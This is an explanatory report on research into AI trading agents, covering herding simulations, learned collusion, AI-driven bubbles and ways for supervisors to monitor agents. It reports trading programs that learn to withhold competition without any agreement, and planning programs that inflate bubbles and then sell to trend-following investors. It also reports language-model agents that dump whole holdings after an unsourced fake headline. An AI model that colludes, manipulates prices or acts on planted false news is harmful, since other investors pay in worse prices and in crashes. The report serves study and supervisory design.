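*AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of research on trading agents, describes more reassuring experiments from the Federal Reserve, in which language models herded less than people and relied mostly on their own information. But it also cites a study in which models copied analysts' ratings that appeared in their prompts. The information agents read may therefore matter at least as much as the model they use.

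### Four hundred agents and a fake headline

*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) reviewed 15 academic designs for trading agents. None described a way to halt trading without waiting for the language model. None of the seven with published code enforced a loss limit outside the model. The most widely used design, TradingAgents, took more than four minutes to reach a decision.

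To find out what harm these gaps could do, Wang and Saxena showed three language models an unsourced report that a company was under investigation. Two of the models sold in every case and the third sold in 77% of cases. When they sold, they nearly always sold the whole holding. Wang and Saxena then simulated a market for a single stock, in which each agent held 300 shares, made a decision every four minutes and followed the responses measured in the first test. They counted a price fall of at least 5% as a crash. The table shows results for 400 agents that followed DeepSeek's responses, unless noted otherwise.

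| Setting | Runs that crashed after the fake headline | Depth of a crash that began elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| No agents | None | 9.2% |
| Agents decide every four minutes | 100% | 17.3% |
| Agents decide every minute | 100% | 35.9% |
| Each agent has its own cycle of 1 to 10 minutes | 13% | 13.3% |
| Three different models | 100% | 12.8% |
| US price bands and pauses | 100% | 12.9% |
| Order freeze and loss limits outside the model | None | 9.2% |

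None of these agents was fast by the standards of share trading. Together they owned 120,000 shares. When a selling program sold the same number over ten minutes, the price fell by 2.6%. After the headline, nearly all the agents sold within four minutes, faster than buyers arrived, and the price fell by 9.6%. If enough agents sell in the same few minutes, a crash can therefore happen without anyone trading in milliseconds.

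The price bands never triggered a pause after the headline, because the five-minute average they follow fell along with the price. Loss limits worked only when they stopped an agent from trading. When each agent instead had to sell after a 3% loss, 400 of 450 shocks ended with the price down by more than half, because each round of sales pushed more agents past their limits.

The simulated market was thin, and every agent held the same stock. In a market five times deeper, 1,500 agents were enough to cause a crash. Wang and Saxena note that this is about 1% of the agent accounts Robinhood had by September 2026. That comparison makes the danger look closer than it is, because at $100 a share, 1,500 agents would hold $45 million of one stock, nearly a fifth of the roughly $250 million in all of Robinhood's agent accounts a month later.

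### How programs learn not to compete

Herding agents hurt themselves as well as others when they sell at the bottom, whereas trading programs that learn to collude profit at other investors' expense. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) found that programs can learn to hold back from competing with one another, although nobody tells them to and they cannot communicate.

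Suppose two traders know that an asset is worth $12 more than its price, and every 1,000 shares they buy raise the price by $1. Both pay the final price. (The example is simpler than the original model, and the numbers are invented.)

| What the traders buy | Rise in price | Profit |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 shares each, competing | $8.00 | $16,000 each |
| 3,000 shares each, holding back | $6.00 | $18,000 each |
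| 4,500 and 3,000, when one breaks ranks | $7.50 | $20,250 and $13,500 |

Both traders do better when both hold back, but either could gain another $2,250 by being the only one to stop. Everyone else is worse off when the two hold back, because the price closes only half of the $12 gap instead of two-thirds.

The programs in the experiment used Q-learning, a simple form of learning by trial and error. Each program kept a table of its estimated earnings from each action in each situation. After each round of trading, it moved the estimate for the action it had taken closer to the actual result. It usually chose the action with the highest estimate but sometimes tried a random one, which it did less often over time. The programs had access to the asset's current value and the previous round's value and price, but not to one another's orders.

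The programs reached high profits in two ways. One works when random trading by others is light and many investors largely ignore short-term news. The programs can then tell from the last price whether a trader bought too much. In the example, the price rises $7.50 instead of $6 when someone does. The programs learn to trade heavily after a large rise and lightly otherwise. Two rounds of heavy trading cost each trader $4,000 compared with holding back. That is more than the $2,250 a trader could gain by buying too much, so doing so loses money overall. Dou and colleagues call this "artificial intelligence".

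The other route, "artificial stupidity", works when there is a lot of random trading. Suppose a program estimates that bold trading earns $16,000 a round and cautious trading $15,000, and it updates its estimates by giving each new result a weight of 10%. If a bold trade then loses $20,000 through bad luck, the estimate for bold trading drops to 0.9 × $16,000 − 0.1 × $20,000 = $12,400. The program switches to cautious trading and seldom makes the bold trades that would correct the estimate. An equally large piece of good luck, a gain of $52,000, would raise the estimate to $19,600, but the program would keep trading boldly until ordinary results brought the estimate back down. So only bad luck has a lasting effect. Once all the programs have become cautious, they share the kind of profits a cartel would earn.

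*AI Trading in Financial Markets* (Goldstein, 2026) reports that profits were above the competitive level when random trading was light or heavy, but not in between. Both routes to these profits made prices less accurate and the asset harder to trade. *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work* (Brown, 2025) objects that collusion requires a secret agreement. This is a fair point about the definition, and Dou and colleagues accept that a stricter one might exclude the route that runs through bad luck. Other investors get worse prices whether or not this counts as collusion. The missing agreement matters more for enforcement, because authorities look for messages or intent and would find neither.

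Learned collusion seems less likely than herding to spread to slow markets. Collusion is easier with fewer traders, as in thinly traded assets, but programs need a lot of training to learn it. In a 2020 experiment on shop prices by Emilio Calvano and colleagues, similar programs needed about 850,000 rounds on average. A bond that trades ten times a day would take more than 300 years to provide that many. Firms could train their programs in a simulator, but the programs would then have learned to hold back from competing with simulated rivals, and real ones might not respond the same way.

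### Programs that plan, and models that speculate

Programs that plan ahead can do more damage. In *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning*, Dou (2026) gave trading programs a module that predicted how today's trades would affect later prices. When an asset's value rose, the programs bought together and pushed the price too high. This drew in investors who buy when prices rise, and the programs then sold to them.

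People who try this face two problems. Once the bubble is large, each has a reason to sell before the others. If no bubble forms, there is little profit to withhold from anyone who stopped cooperating. The programs overcame both problems without communicating, in markets where many investors followed the trend.

Language models can produce bubbles too. Lopez-Lira (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Trade?*, built a market with an order book and eight traders, all running on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Two traders had no special instructions, two were optimists, two were market makers and two were speculators. They traded a share that paid an average dividend of $1.40 a round, while cash earned 5%, so the share was worth $1.40 / 0.05 = $28. The price rose towards $28 within 15 rounds when it started at $14, but stayed far above $28 when it started at $56.

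The design may explain part of this difference. Two of the eight traders were told to be optimistic, and none were told to be pessimistic. The rules also banned short selling, which is selling borrowed shares to profit from a fall, so a trader that thought the price was too high could sell only the shares it owned. The more useful finding is that the models, unlike programs that learn from profit, followed their instructions even when this lost them money. A careless instruction that thousands of customers copy could therefore cause trouble even if no model learned to collude.

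### What a simulated market can show

Goldstein argues that experiments on AI agents carry over to real markets better than experiments on people, because the agents cannot tell an experiment from a real market. This is reasonable for a Q-learning program, which receives only numbers, but doubtful for language models. Wang and Saxena showed Google's Gemini a false report that hackers had posted from the Associated Press's account in 2013. Gemini sold in 28% of cases and often identified the report as the hoax. When the researchers replaced "Barack Obama" with "the President", it sold in 96%.

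Even an agent that behaves identically in both settings faces different conditions in a real market, including unfamiliar rivals, human traders and firms that change their software after a loss. Language models also imitate human traders poorly. In *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026) repeated classic trading experiments with language models and found that prices settled more slowly than with people, or never settled. *Behavioral Consistency Validation for LLM Agents* (2026) found that models switching between trading styles only partly matched theories of human investors.

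Simulations are most useful for finding how things could go wrong and for comparing safeguards under the same conditions. Wang and Saxena's results are good evidence that a loss limit should stop an agent instead of making it sell. They provide almost no evidence of how likely a crash is, because the researchers chose how many agents there were, what they held and how easily the price moved.

BIS's *Project Logos* (2026) describes a simulated market in which language models manage portfolios alongside managers that follow fixed rules. The Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank are partners in the project, which aims to find what makes the models act alike, test them under stress and try ways of changing their behaviour. It suits the question of slower decisions because portfolio managers do not compete to trade microseconds faster. In June 2026 the project was still under way, with a report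 planned but no results published.

### Reasons to doubt that speed will spread

Sceptics expect variety to limit herding, and the simulations partly support them. Mixing three models made a crash that began elsewhere shallower, though every run with 400 agents still crashed after the fake headline. Letting agents decide on their own schedules helped more. Only 13% of runs then crashed, but 97% did when there were 600 agents. Variety therefore raises the number of agents needed for a crash but does not rule one out. Real agents also differ in what they own and in how much they may do without asking permission.

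Language models are too slow for the fastest trading, and Lopez-Lira had to run the market in rounds because the models could not respond in real time. But they could still speed up decisions that now take hours, since an agent that needs four minutes would be very fast by comparison. Models can also write programs that run faster than they do.

Slower decisions might even calm markets. In Wang and Saxena's simulation, agents that decided every four minutes deepened a crash much less than agents that decided every minute, because the delay gave buyers time to arrive. But extra reasoning may have the opposite effect. *Machine Spirits* (2026) tested one language model, Qwen3-14B, with its step-by-step reasoning switched on and off. Bubbles formed in all 20 runs with reasoning and in none of the 40 without, perhaps because reasoning led the model to buy an overpriced asset in the hope of selling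 it for more. One small model is weak evidence, but the result does count against assuming that a more thoughtful agent is safer.

Gong (2026), in *AI Agents in Financial Markets*, expects agents to remain supervised assistants with limited powers in the near term, consistent with the caution firms have reported in surveys. People also herd without AI. In August 2007, investment funds with similar statistical strategies lost heavily within days, after one or more of them sold and drove prices against the rest. Aldridge and Krawciw (2026), in *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance*, call this the closest precedent for crowding among AI agents. A fair test therefore compares AI agents with people, who already panic, and the evidence from that comparison is mixed.

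Machine speed seems most likely to spread first to decisions that one customer can carry out alone, such as moving a deposit, leaving a fund or selling a few shares. A large bond sale, by contrast, still needs a buyer who agrees to the price.

### What supervisors would need to see

Supervisors could check whether machine speed is spreading by measuring reaction times. Banks record when each withdrawal request arrives, and fund managers and electronic bond platforms keep similar records. These records would show whether the typical delay between bad news and the resulting requests had fallen from hours to minutes. Supervisors would also need to know which requests came from AI agents, because people using phones can also act quickly.

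Supervisors could measure herding by comparing agents with human customers who trade the same share on the same day. Suppose 100 agent accounts trade a bank's shares and 80 of them sell, when about half normally would. The excess is 30 percentage points, and chance would explain about four of those. If human customers show the same excess, the news probably explains it. If they do not, the agents have something in common, and supervisors would need to know each agent's model, instructions and news sources to identify it.

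Outages at AI companies offer another way to test how much investors rely on AI. Qiang Cheng, Pengkai Lin and Yue Zhao found that trading in US shares fell during ChatGPT outages, which suggests that some investors already depended on it. Supervisors could check whether buyers disappear from a bond market when a popular model goes down.

Learned collusion would leave different traces:

| What to look at | Herding | Learned collusion |
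|---|---|---|
| Trades | Many agents on the same side at once | Agents trade less than their information justifies |
| Profits | Often losses, when all sell together | Steadily higher than competition would allow |
| Prices | Sudden moves, often followed by a recovery | Slow to reflect news |
| Response when one agent trades heavily | No punishment | Others may trade heavily for a while, then hold back again |

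The response in the last row is the most informative. Officials could rarely observe it in a live market, but they could run copies of firms' programs together in a simulation, force one to trade heavily and watch the others. If the others retaliated, that would suggest they had learned to punish heavy trading. If they carried on as before, they might have become cautious through bad luck in training, and retraining them with more random trials might correct this.

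Supervisors can detect some of this from price records alone by looking at how prices move over time. *Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets* (2026) concludes that regulators need statistics on these movements, such as the variance ratio. If daily price changes are independent, the variance of five-day changes should be five times the daily variance. A figure of eight times would mean that rises tend to follow rises, as they would if agents were chasing a trend, but it would not identify the agents.

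Meng and Chen (2026), in *AI Disclosures and Fund Return Comovement*, use public filings to test whether funds that use AI move together. They link investment advisers' statements about AI to their funds' monthly returns and holdings. But monthly figures are too coarse to show a run that lasts an afternoon, and an adviser that discloses AI may use it only to summarise documents. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* found no study that had recorded coordination between agents at different firms in a live market. Each firm can see only its own agents, so a supervisor would have to collect those records.
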